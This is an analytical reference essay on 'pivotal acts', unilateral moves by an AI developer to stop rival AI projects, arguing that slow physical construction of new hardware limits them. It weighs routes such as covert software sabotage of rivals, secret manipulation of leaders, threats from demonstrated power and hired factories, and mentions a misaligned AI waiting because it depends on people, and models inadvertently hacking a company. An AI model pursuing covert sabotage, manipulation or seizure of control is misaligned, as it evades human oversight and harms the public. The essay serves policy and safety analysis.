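# Slow physical build-up as an argument against unilateral decisive action by AI developers

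## The proposal for one decisive act, and the argument from slow construction

A pivotal act is a single large action that ends the danger of someone building a catastrophic AI. The term is used in writing about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend. The usual proposal is that a developer with an aligned AI should use it for such an act. In the most criticized version, the developer acts unilaterally, without the agreement of governments or other developers. The idea comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Critics have attacked its legitimacy and worried about how such plans affect the people who hold them. Another criticism is that the act may take longer than the developer's head start lasts, because even if an AI designs a machine quickly, somebody still has to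 build it from parts that other machines make.

### Why one project would act for everyone

Several developers are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the cognitive work that people do. Those who favour a pivotal act hold that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. If they are right, one careless project may be enough for a catastrophe, however careful the rest are. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argues that a pact among the big actors to hold off would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. He also argues that building a system that is safe only because it is weak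 would not help, just as building a sponge, which is very safe, would not keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

The remaining option is for an early and careful project to stop the others during the short time when few can match its capabilities. Yudkowsky puts this time at "six months or three years" in one passage of the essay and at three months to two years elsewhere. He also argues that the act has to be a big one. In his view there are no "pivotal weak uses" of AI, because if a weak and obviously safe system could do the job, people could do it now.

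MIRI (2017) had earlier set out much the same plan, reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. MIRI argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what long-run future it wants. Before that can begin, the *acute risk period* has to end. This is the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Ending it requires what MIRI called a risk-mitigating technology, and the most likely way to get one soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. For that, a project needs an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of abilities, and a large enough lead over its competitors to leave substantial time for safety work. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met its conditions.

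The argument from slow construction is an objection to one step in this sequence, the step from an AI doing the engineering work to a working technology. MIRI gave no estimate of how long that step would take.

### What counts as pivotal

The term "pivotal act" dates from 2015 and comes from Arbital, a wiki for alignment concepts. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The page calls the term "guarded", meaning that readers should avoid stretching it, because people will always be tempted to argue that their own project is relevant to the fate of the world. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market does not qualify. Even raising the odds of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

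A pivotal act has to change the situation fundamentally. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that uploads fifty researchers, copying their minds into software, and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. The world would not yet be safe, but the researchers would have practically unlimited time to solve alignment while little time passed for everyone else. Another example is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, meaning AIs far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Most of the dispute is about this second kind of act. Arbital classes a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which is a little odd because some opponents of lone action would prefer something close to it.

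The meaning of "pivotal" has still drifted. At first it covered catastrophes as well as rescues, and Arbital did not record until late 2021 that researchers now used it only for good events. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, reports that the term spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Its author first heard people discussing the term in 2020 and thinks most people learned it from context and never read the definition. The post complains in particular of readers who apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter there allowed one exception, a six-year delay combined with a plan that was sure to work given six years.

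Because the act must have a lasting effect, Yudkowsky rejected a reader's suggestion of a nuclear strike on every chip factory on Earth. People would rebuild the factories within a generation, he answered, and the old danger would return. Nanomachines that melted all the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI systems) and then stopped anyone from networking new ones would count. The requirement of permanence matters to the argument about construction because it excludes a strike with existing bombs and favours machines that nobody has yet built.

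Destroying all GPUs is Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act. He calls it unrealistic and does not advocate it, because the machines would have to hunt for GPUs in the open world without harming people or anything else of value, and aligning an AI to build and direct them would be needlessly hard. In *AGI Ruin*, he explains that he uses the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power an effective act would take. He also uses it because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unsayable, and if this one outrages people, he can tell them he has no intention of doing it. He has not named the act he does have in mind, so critics are left to argue against the example instead.

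A related term is *decisive strategic advantage*, which Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to allow complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how whoever gained such an advantage by developing superintelligence could use it to stop all other AI programmes by force. A decisive act does not have to involve domination, since uploading fifty researchers, for example, requires dominating nobody. But the difference is small for acts of prevention, as Yudkowsky has acknowledged, because machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could also melt other things, or credibly threaten to.

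### The argument in steps

The counter-argument was stated plainly in 2022, in a long LessWrong comment by the user anonymousaisafety. The thread concerned whether states, acting together and openly, might develop ways to shut down dangerous AI hardware, which Yudkowsky had called "obviously impossible in real life". The commenter was surprised that readers did not hold the pivotal act to the same standard, and argued that such acts are limited by resources and time rather than intelligence. A superhuman AI could supply the designs, but people would then have to build new supply chains, factories and machinery before it had anything like the influence that the proposal assumes. Much of the comment describes the engineering this would require.

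The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but argued that the tools to do it do not exist today. They said a period of *physical bootstrapping* has to come first, in which today's machines, workers and suppliers build the better machines that the AI's plans require. Another reader made the fair point that nearly all of the comment is about a company hiding its activities from its own government, so the argument has much less force against a state or a state-backed developer.

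With its tacit parts filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A decisive act that lasts needs physical means that do not yet exist.
2. Building them takes steps that intelligence can shorten but cannot remove.
3. These steps take longer than the developer's lead lasts, or longer than others need to respond.
4. So a lone system is less likely to be able to end the acute risk period.
5. The same delay holds back a misaligned system, one that does not pursue what its developers or users intend, and this gives others time.
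6. So strategies that distribute the work among many actors gain in comparison.

The proponents partly concede step 1. If no weak use of AI is pivotal, and the standard example is a swarm of machines that nobody can make today, then something must be built before the act can happen. Step 1 would not apply to an act that worked entirely through software or persuasion.

Yudkowsky disagrees with step 2 of the argument. In *AGI Ruin* he holds that a sufficiently capable AI with an ordinary connection to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap" to overpowering capabilities without human infrastructure. In his example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then persuades or pays someone to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny first factory, which builds the rest. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do,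 and although he is describing a hostile AI, an aligned one could presumably take the same route. If he is right, the slow steps shrink to a few deliveries and an afternoon of lab work, but the other routes seem to depend much more on industry. No one has made a nanofactory by any method, and his objection relies heavily on an example that nobody can yet test.

Neither side needs to predict how fast AI itself will improve, because the argument from slow construction would apply even if superintelligence arrived overnight. Some alignment researchers had already set pivotal acts aside for a different reason. They expected capabilities to rise gradually, with several projects close together and plenty of warning. To use invented figures, if a weapon takes a year to design and two years to build, an AI might cut the design time to an afternoon. Most of the building would remain, and machine tools,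 chemical reactions and failed prototypes would limit how much the AI could speed it up.

### The condition for success

Step 3 compares three lengths of time. The build-up time, B, runs from having a capable AI to having the physical means for a decisive act. The lead, L, is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next in AI capability. The response time, R, is what others need to notice the build-up and stop, seize, copy or counter it. The condition for a lone act to succeed, in a summary that is this reference's own and not taken from any of the writers discussed, is then:

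**B < L and B < R**

The developer needs both a long enough lead over its rivals and enough secrecy to avoid being stopped by force. A ten-year lead won't save the plan if soldiers arrive in the eighth month, nor will perfect secrecy if the nearest rival is careless and only six weeks behind.

The project also can't use all of its lead, L, for building. MIRI wanted the lead to be large so that the project would have time for safety work, and checking whether the AI is aligned leaves less time for construction unless the two can overlap. Overlapping them could mean sending half-checked designs to a factory, which is the sort of thing the safety work is meant to prevent. On Yudkowsky's figures, the whole window might be as short as three months.

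An advantage in AI is not yet a military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race between states to build superintelligence, notes that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if transformative AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. That is one possible course of events, and the paper treats superintelligence as the clearest case for such an advantage. Even with superintelligence, according to the paper, the leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. This is a demanding task that would involve a great deal of hardware.

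As for R, governments can respond without advanced AI of their own. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), some leaders may turn to preventive action if a rival seems likely to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power through AI. They can respond only after somebody notices the project, so concealment lengthens R and a large building site shortens it. Yudkowsky writes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice". He meant this as a reason the AI must be aligned before the attempt, but it also counts against any plan that needs a long run of visible prototypes.

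Yudkowsky has also conceded in writing that, even with alignment solved, he does not see how a developer would realistically get into a position to carry out a pivotal act. He expects that neither the owners of the big laboratories nor their governments would knowingly go along with one. He still considers this problem easier than alignment.

### What kind of argument it is

Nobody knows B, L or R, so step 4 is only a claim about likelihood. Success becomes less likely as construction time increases and more likely with a longer lead or better concealment. A reader who gives Yudkowsky's beaker a one-in-three chance of working should perhaps consider the lone act a poor bet, but could not call it impossible.

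Step 5 matters because the case for a pivotal act depends heavily on urgency. If a careless rival's AI could kill everyone within days of being switched on, even a poor chance of preventing that may be worth taking. If the rival's AI has to bootstrap too, the deadline is later. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) gives some support for this. It points out that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably bring about its own end too, so an AI that depends on people to keep the power on has a reason to wait.

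But slow construction need not delay a destructive act as much as a protective one. A protective act has to spare nearly everything, reach every competitor and keep working for years, while a destructive act has none of these requirements. An AI that was willing to perish with its victims could cause a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Step 5 is therefore weaker than step 4, although both rest on the same facts about factories.

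The last step compares a lone act with alternatives such as coalitions and defensive technology. Showing that a lone act will probably fail does not show that these would succeed, so people can accept the first five steps and still disagree sharply about what follows from them. For example, MIRI (2024) reports that the institute turned in 2023 to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, still with the aim of ending the acute risk period. Its stated reason is that governments had come to seem more likely to act, not that factories are slow to build. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI's governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They judge an American race for unilateral control unacceptably dangerous, and they list maintaining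 a lead in AI capability and converting it into a decisive advantage over other actors as separate difficulties. They are also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some weapons, above all biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

The argument from slow construction is separate from the moral objection to a pivotal act, which is that no company should seize that much power over everyone else. The moral objection would apply even to an act that was sure to work. Andrew Critch raises a related objection in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepts that humanity should make a large change of course but objects to a single agent making all of it. If the nanofactory turned out to take a week to build, the argument from slow construction would fail, but the moral objection would still hold. Consent from every government would remove most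 of the moral objection, but the factories would take just as long to build, though far fewer people would try to stop them.

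## Whether a decisive act needs new hardware at all

The argument from slow construction assumes that a lasting decisive act needs physical means that do not yet exist. If that assumption is false, the build-up time B is close to zero, and the speed of factory construction hardly matters. A developer could act from its own data centre on the day its AI became capable enough. The stock example, a swarm of GPU-melting machines, fits the assumption, but Yudkowsky chose it as an illustration, and it does not rule out other kinds of act.

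### The day after the GPUs melt

In the LessWrong thread where anonymousaisafety set out the argument, another critic asked what the AGI team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. The critic wrote that every government on Earth would then regard the team as an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild their chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. A defender of pivotal acts agreed that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. The defender suggested two ways to do this, without claiming that either was realistic. An AGI could run a propaganda campaign, which might avoid angering governments, or nanomachines that nobody could easily eradicate could destroy GPUs. The critic expected people to get around whatever definition of a GPU was built into the nanomachines, and thought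 that any truly pivotal act would turn the team into a world government.

That last claim may go too far, but the exchange provides a standard for judging other proposals: a lone act has to be both complete and permanent. To be complete, it must reach every project that could build a dangerous AI, including state projects and projects the planner has never heard of, as well as offline reserves such as spare chips in a warehouse or a model copy on a disk in a safe. To be permanent, it must keep working after the victims have rebuilt and studied how the attacker did it.

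anonymousaisafety put completeness at 100% of adversaries. This is stricter than the purpose requires, since a few thousand surviving chips do no harm if nobody can train a dangerous system on them. But better algorithms keep lowering the number of chips that such a system needs, and one missed project may be enough for the catastrophe. Suppose, to invent some figures, that there are ten rival projects and that an attack has a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all ten is then only about 60%.

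The best objection to the premise is that some routes to a decisive act seem to need almost no construction. A developer might disable its rivals through software, persuade the public or its leaders, demonstrate its power and then bargain, or pay people who already run factories.

### Disabling rivals through software

AI projects run on networked machines and share a good deal of code. One participant in the thread imagined an AI that spent a month finding flaws in that code and then produced something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009. Such an attack could erase a rival's models and data, spoil its training runs or leave some of its machines unusable, and it would not require a factory.

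Events in 2026 made this harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. By September, OpenAI had judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

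On 5 December, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Finding them required no hardware beyond the data centres the companies already had. In principle, a secret flaw of this sort could let its finder read protected messages or pass as a trusted user, which a developer planning to act alone would value highly.

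The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell how much access the flaws would give. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The episode is less encouraging as a model for a decisive act than it first looks. Two competitors made the discovery separately in recent months, and although they are keeping the exact dates secret, neither seems to have had the capability to itself for long. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already issued "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027 instead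 of several years later. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, support the US government's call for everyone to hurry. A secret that might have been useful for years may now work for only months against anyone who heeds the warning, as serious AI projects are likely to do.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Defenders were partly lucky in the timing. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its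 algorithms. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that such algorithms depend on. Defenders would then have nothing safe to move to, and the software route would look much stronger.

The two companies also reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, rather than acting alone. This is some evidence about how leading developers behave, though a company that meant to use such a flaw would have kept it secret from the public.

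### What Stuxnet achieved

anonymousaisafety cited Stuxnet as a warning against expecting too much from software. The makers of the worm had one kind of machine to attack and knew its exact set-up. Even so, the commenter wrote, the job probably took two states, and the best estimate was that it destroyed "maybe 10%" of Iran's centrifuges.

The figure is fairly well supported. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used the quarterly reports of international nuclear inspectors to show that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was about 11.5% of the 8,692 installed at the peak. The paper was less sure of the cause. Up to ten per cent of centrifuges of this type broke each year in normal operation, and nobody could confirm that the plant used the motor controllers that Stuxnet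 looked for. The paper called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. By the following autumn, the researchers' institute was more definite. Its report attributes the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges to the worm and adds that Iran turned off many more (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011).

A plant's output is a better measure of lasting damage than the number of machines broken. Albright and colleagues report that the plant's production of low-enriched uranium increased significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, roughly the period of the damage, and held steady for months afterwards, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to achieve. In a February 2011 update quoted by Iran Times, they concluded that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium. They still called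 the effect significant, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), partly because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges and so could not replace them indefinitely. A software attack on an AI project would likewise do more lasting harm if the victim could not easily buy new chips.

Whoever wanted the Iranian programme stopped had to try again by other means. The Intercept (2021) describes an explosion and fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and further blasts there in April 2021. Israeli strikes later disabled the site's power supply. *Natanz enrichment site targeted in strikes* (Israel National News), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the resulting loss at about 14,000 centrifuges, roughly fourteen times the number usually attributed to the worm.

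Even the worm needed some physical help, because the control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet. Someone must have carried it in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly. An attacker trying to reach a rival's offline reserves has the same difficulty at every site.

Stuxnet's damage is not an upper limit on what a cyberattack can do, however, since its makers may have wanted modest damage that nobody would trace. In that case, it may have succeeded for a while. In *Security Studies*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from the case that such weapons are so complex to make that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume. A very capable AI would remove much of that complexity, since it could tailor hundreds of attacks at once. It would have a harder time preventing recovery, because the target would have spare parts and engineers who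 could begin repairs the next day.

The hardest version to answer is covert sabotage. Someone in the thread proposed an attack whose only effect is to stop a rival's AI from doing anything useful. A rival that blames its own engineers for the failures has no reason to rebuild, let alone call in the army. The sabotage could last until somebody found it, which might take years if the victim is careless, though rivals will have their own AI systems to search their code. Once a state discovers the sabotage, the saboteur could keep the state's project switched off only by controlling the state's buildings and chip supply, which would require force or the state's agreement.

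### Persuading the public or its leaders

Persuasion has an advantage over sabotage because the AI's developer would not have to build anything. If an AI convinced the main governments to ban dangerous AI development and enforce the ban, they could use the police, inspectors and armies they already command.

AI systems are already good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. On questions of British policy, AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, had done paid research and stood to win cash prizes. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after a conversation with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after a conversation with a human persuader. AI was also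 more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. Its advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements.

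The effects fade, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect no longer was. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A change of opinion that lasts less than a year might be long enough to pass a law, but it would not sustain a ban for decades unless institutions maintained the ban.

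The same researchers doubt that a persuasive AI would always reach its intended targets, and a field experiment gives good reason for that doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some began to receive a version that covertly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

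Lack of opportunity seems to explain much of the difference. After five of the eight weeks, the researchers added features to the chatbot's platform to encourage talk about economics, but the chatbot still never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people they targeted. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company must persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash. A developer acting alone therefore could not persuade people effectively without alerting everybody else.

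All these studies tested current models on members of the public, so they can't rule out a superintelligence that is far more persuasive, or one that concentrates on a few dozen officials in the right posts. Those officials would have advisers, opponents and probably AI systems of their own, which makes lasting control of them doubtful but not impossible. Foreign governments are a further difficulty, and anonymousaisafety found it hard to imagine an American media campaign shutting down state-sponsored research in China.

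If open persuasion worked, the act would no longer be unilateral, because governments would have agreed to it and would be enforcing it, which is what many opponents of lone action want. Covert manipulation of leaders would require neither new hardware nor real consent, but it would last only until the deception failed or the leaders lost office.

### Bargaining from demonstrated power

A developer could show what its AI can do and demand that its rivals stop, instead of disabling them. If enough of them believed the threat, this could halt several projects at once, perhaps including some that the developer did not know about. anonymousaisafety objected that states don't generally negotiate with terrorists. The developer would have to convince states that it could carry out the threat, and it would have to be safe from a first strike while it did so. An AI company is not safe, because its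 staff and data centres are in some country's territory, where police can search them with a warrant and other countries can hit them with missiles.

Software attacks are also hard to use as threats, because a demonstration teaches the victims what to fix. The cryptography disclosure shows that they need little detail. The two companies named no algorithm and published no method, yet the discovery led them to bring forward their own defences by years. A developer might not convince anyone unless it displayed its best attacks, but it would then begin to lose them as the victims fixed the flaws. A threat of physical destruction would stay effective for longer, but the developer would need the means to carry it out, which it lacks if the argument from slow construction is right.

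Even if a threat succeeds, a state that promises to stop may continue in a closed facility, and its competitors will suspect as much. To check, somebody has to enter the building, which requires either the state's permission or enough force to enter without it.

Offers may work better than threats. One commenter in the thread suggested a contract under which developers agree in advance to stop if the first one to build an AGI asks them to, in return for good treatment from that developer. The contract needs no machines as long as those who sign it keep their word, and the decisive act would then have to stop only the few who refused to cooperate. But one of them could plausibly be a state with a secret programme, and the developer would need force against it, either its own or that of the states that had signed.

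### Paying people who already run factories

An AI without a body can still place orders. Its developer could hire contractors, rent laboratories and buy whole companies, and many of the people involved would not need to know what the work was for. On this view, the developer can use existing industry, which is enormous, and does not have to reproduce it.

anonymousaisafety considered this route too and thought it would save less time than it seems to. It makes little difference whether the developer gets a factory by purchase, by outbidding the usual customers, by manipulating the owners or by armed force. Even highly automated plants make particular products. They depend on people to bring in materials, move half-finished goods between production lines and test the results, and someone has to alter the machines physically before they will make anything else.

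How much time the developer saves therefore depends on what it orders. It can quickly get existing goods and services, such as ordinary drones, vehicles and security guards. A well-planned attack with these might wreck many data centres in a night, but people would rebuild, so it fails the test of permanence, as does the strike on the chip factories that Yudkowsky rejected. A new product would again require time for retooling and testing. Yudkowsky's beaker of mail-ordered proteins is an extreme form of hired labour, and it works only if molecular nanotechnology can skip the industrial stages.

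A rich developer could also create a shortage of advanced chips by contracting for much of the world's output. Its private competitors might then fall behind for as long as the contracts and the money lasted. This would do little against state projects, because a government that wanted the chips could override the contracts.

Hired labour depends on the workers' consent from the start, since they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. It suits a short job that looks innocent, but the people hired to keep every country's AI programme closed for years would amount to a private army or a police force.

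### Which acts escape the premise

Open persuasion and freely accepted bargains need no new hardware because they use the physical power that states already have. But they also need those states' agreement, so they are not the unilateral action that the argument is meant to rule out. The real exception is a developer that secretly manipulates a few leaders. The experiments of 2026 count against covert influence over the general public but give little guidance about this narrower case.

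A short delay could be another exception. Suppose a developer needed only six more months to finish a reliable alignment method. Software sabotage might delay its rivals that long without any construction, and the method might then make further force unnecessary. But the rivals would still have to adopt the method, and a rival that did not believe in the danger might not do so.

Otherwise, sabotage, threats and hired labour only postpone the need for physical power. The delay may still help the developer, because setting every rival back by a time d increases its lead from L to L + d. To use invented figures again, a developer with a six-month lead cannot complete an eighteen-month build-up in time. If it first sets all its rivals back by fifteen months, it has twenty-one months and can finish. But an open attack also shortens the response time R, because governments that might have taken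 two years to notice a strange factory would start looking immediately. Sabotage that nobody recognizes could lengthen the lead without shortening the response time, but it would have to go unrecognized in every rival project until the build-up was complete.

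## The steps between a design and a working machine

Sabotage or bargaining can at best give a developer time to build something. How much time it needs depends on the steps between the AI finishing a design and a machine working as planned. anonymousaisafety, who had worked on systems that combine hardware and software, estimated that "probably less than 1%" of engineering effort goes into thinking of a solution and the rest goes into making it work.

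That figure probably understates how useful AI would be. Much of the other 99% is also thinking, since engineers spend long hours working out why a prototype failed, and a superintelligence could do that quickly too. The build-up time B depends on the steps in which everybody, including the AI, has to wait.

### From the design to the parts

The commenter worked through the case of nanomachines that melt GPUs. The AI would have to design the machines, including their power supplies, processors, sensors and control software. These design choices constrain one another. For example, the heat needed to wreck a chip factory and the number of machines together determine how much energy each machine must carry. The AI would also have to design the equipment that makes the processors, the equipment that assembles the machines, and something to carry the machines to their targets if they couldn't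 get there on their own.

Then the project has to get parts. Even if the production equipment needs only standard chips, delivery takes 12 to 15 weeks in normal times, according to the commenter's 2022 figures, and 52 weeks or more for some components during the chip shortage of that period. An online shop can deliver one processor the next day, but a factory needs tens of thousands of components. A careful builder may buy an entire production run so that every part comes from the same machines. Some workshop equipment, such as room-sized computer-controlled cutting machines, comes from a handful of suppliers who build each one to order, and the waits are about as long.

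In the unlucky case, the production equipment needs chips that nobody has made before. The commenter estimated that a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a fab, or chip factory, even when the right machines are already there. Customers seldom notice this delay because fabs make the same products continuously, but it becomes obvious when demand jumps. A custom chip may also need a custom machine to make it, and that machine may need custom parts. The commenter compared this to Factorio, a video game in which players build production lines that supply other production lines.

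After all this, the assembled machine will probably not work. A batch of components may be faulty, or the engineers may have misunderstood how physics works at that scale. They have to find the cause, change the design and build again, which the commenter expected to take months or years. Any new parts mean another wait of 12 to 15 weeks.

Parts are scarce again in 2026, largely because of demand from AI. In July, *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity* (Liu, 2026) reported waits of six months for some of Analog Devices' chips and 52 weeks for STMicroelectronics' microcontrollers, the small processors that run much industrial machinery. Wafer fabrication and packaging were both taking longer, according to *MCU lead times stretch, but industry holds the line* (Liu, 2026). In August, the supply of ordinary capacitors, which steady the voltage on circuit boards, was fairly stable,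 but some high-specification types for AI servers took nearly 40 weeks, according to *AI server demand pushes high-end MLCC lead times toward 40 weeks* (Wang, 2026).

Circuit boards have the longest waits. The Global Electronics Association warned of worsening shortages in a November alert, *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026). Hart (2026) reports in *AI Server Demand Stretches PCB Lead Times to 30 Months* that the association put the wait at 30 months for some orders of AI-server boards, which can have as many as 90 layers.

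Lead times like these are what suppliers quote for new orders. A rich developer could outbid other buyers, hunt for existing stock or design around scarce parts, and an AI that knew every parts catalogue would be very good at designing around them. Hart also reports that carmakers and makers of medical devices are losing their share of boards to AI servers, so some customers get priority. But the 30-month wait applies to the AI industry's own boards, so money can shorten the wait but not eliminate it.

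### Why existing factories are hard to repurpose

A developer that took over a running factory would still have to go through these steps, because its machines would need refitting for the new product. New software cannot change a mould, so workers would first have to obtain a new one.

3D printers also leave steps between a design and a working machine, although many people think of them as an exception, which the commenter complained about. Each printer handles only certain materials and shapes. Somebody often has to remove supports that are not part of the design, and the output is usually a component that somebody still has to screw, weld or bolt to others.

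Some factories accept designs from strangers. A chip foundry will make the circuit a customer sends, and a machine shop will cut metal to a drawing, because each uses the same basic process for every job. A project whose machine consisted entirely of such parts could move much faster than the commenter's chain of steps implies. But existing plants can't make nanomachines, and the commenter added that sending novel designs to an outside fab would reveal them.

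The developer can't easily prepare a suitable factory in advance, either. Engineers design a product first and then the tools to make it, so they couldn't start until they knew what the factory had to make for the AI. The commenter would not have known where to begin if asked to build a factory ready for a future AGI.

An AI also cannot simply read how existing companies do their work. Much of the information is secret, and engineers leave a good deal out of their documents because they dislike writing them. The commenter cites the F-1 engine, which powered the Saturn V Moon rocket, and argues that large projects depend more on an organisation's collective knowledge than on its documents. An AI could perhaps recover that knowledge by interviewing staff or working alongside them, but either would take time.

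This part of the argument will weaken as robots improve. A general-purpose robot could load materials, change tooling and move half-finished goods after only a software update. If factories already relied on such robots when a superintelligence arrived, it would have much less to rebuild than it would today.

### The critical path

Adding up the time for every step would overstate the delay, because many steps can run at the same time. Project managers call the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the *critical path*. This chain determines how long the project takes, so speeding up a step outside it saves no time.

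Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the basic point. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

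More generally, suppose that thinking takes up a fraction f of the critical path and becomes s times faster. The new length, as a share of the old, is

**(1 − f) + f/s**

However large s becomes, this never falls below 1 − f.

The durations in the next example are invented. A team wants to build a machine with one custom part and needs a new tool to make that part. The first three machines fail their tests. The team revises the design after each failure, and the fourth machine works.

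| Step (invented durations, in weeks) | First machine | Each redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 26 | 8 |
| Wait for standard parts | 14 | 0 |
| Build or alter the tool | 12 | 6 |
| Make the custom part | 8 | 8 |
| Assemble | 4 | 4 |
| Test | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **70** | **32** |

Workers also have to prepare a clean room, a workshop with almost no dust, before assembly can start. This takes 30 weeks and can begin once the design is ready. The parts and the tool take 34 weeks, so the clean room doesn't delay assembly. The first machine takes 70 weeks and the redesigns take another 96, for a total of 166 weeks, or a little over three years.

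If an AI did all the design work instantly, it would save 26 weeks on the first design and 24 on the redesigns, leaving 116 weeks. The project would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

The AI gains more by making fewer mistakes. Each redesign takes 24 weeks even when thinking takes no time, so a project that needed one redesign would finish in 68 weeks, and a project that needed none would finish in 44. If the standard parts for the 44-week project were also in stock and arrived in 2 weeks instead of 14, it would finish only 4 weeks sooner, not 12, because the project would then have to wait for the clean room.

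With a two-year lead, the developer in this example would succeed if it needed one redesign but fail if it needed three. The dispute over build-up time is therefore largely about how many physical trials a superintelligence would need and how long each would take.

### What intelligence can shorten

Yudkowsky and Soares think the shopping trip makes the problem look worse than it is, because better thinking can also reduce the need for experiments. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes several ways to do this. A reasoner may realise that old observations already contain the answer, or may find a faster test that is just as reliable. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one and separate the results afterwards. It might also build equipment that does experiments faster than people can.

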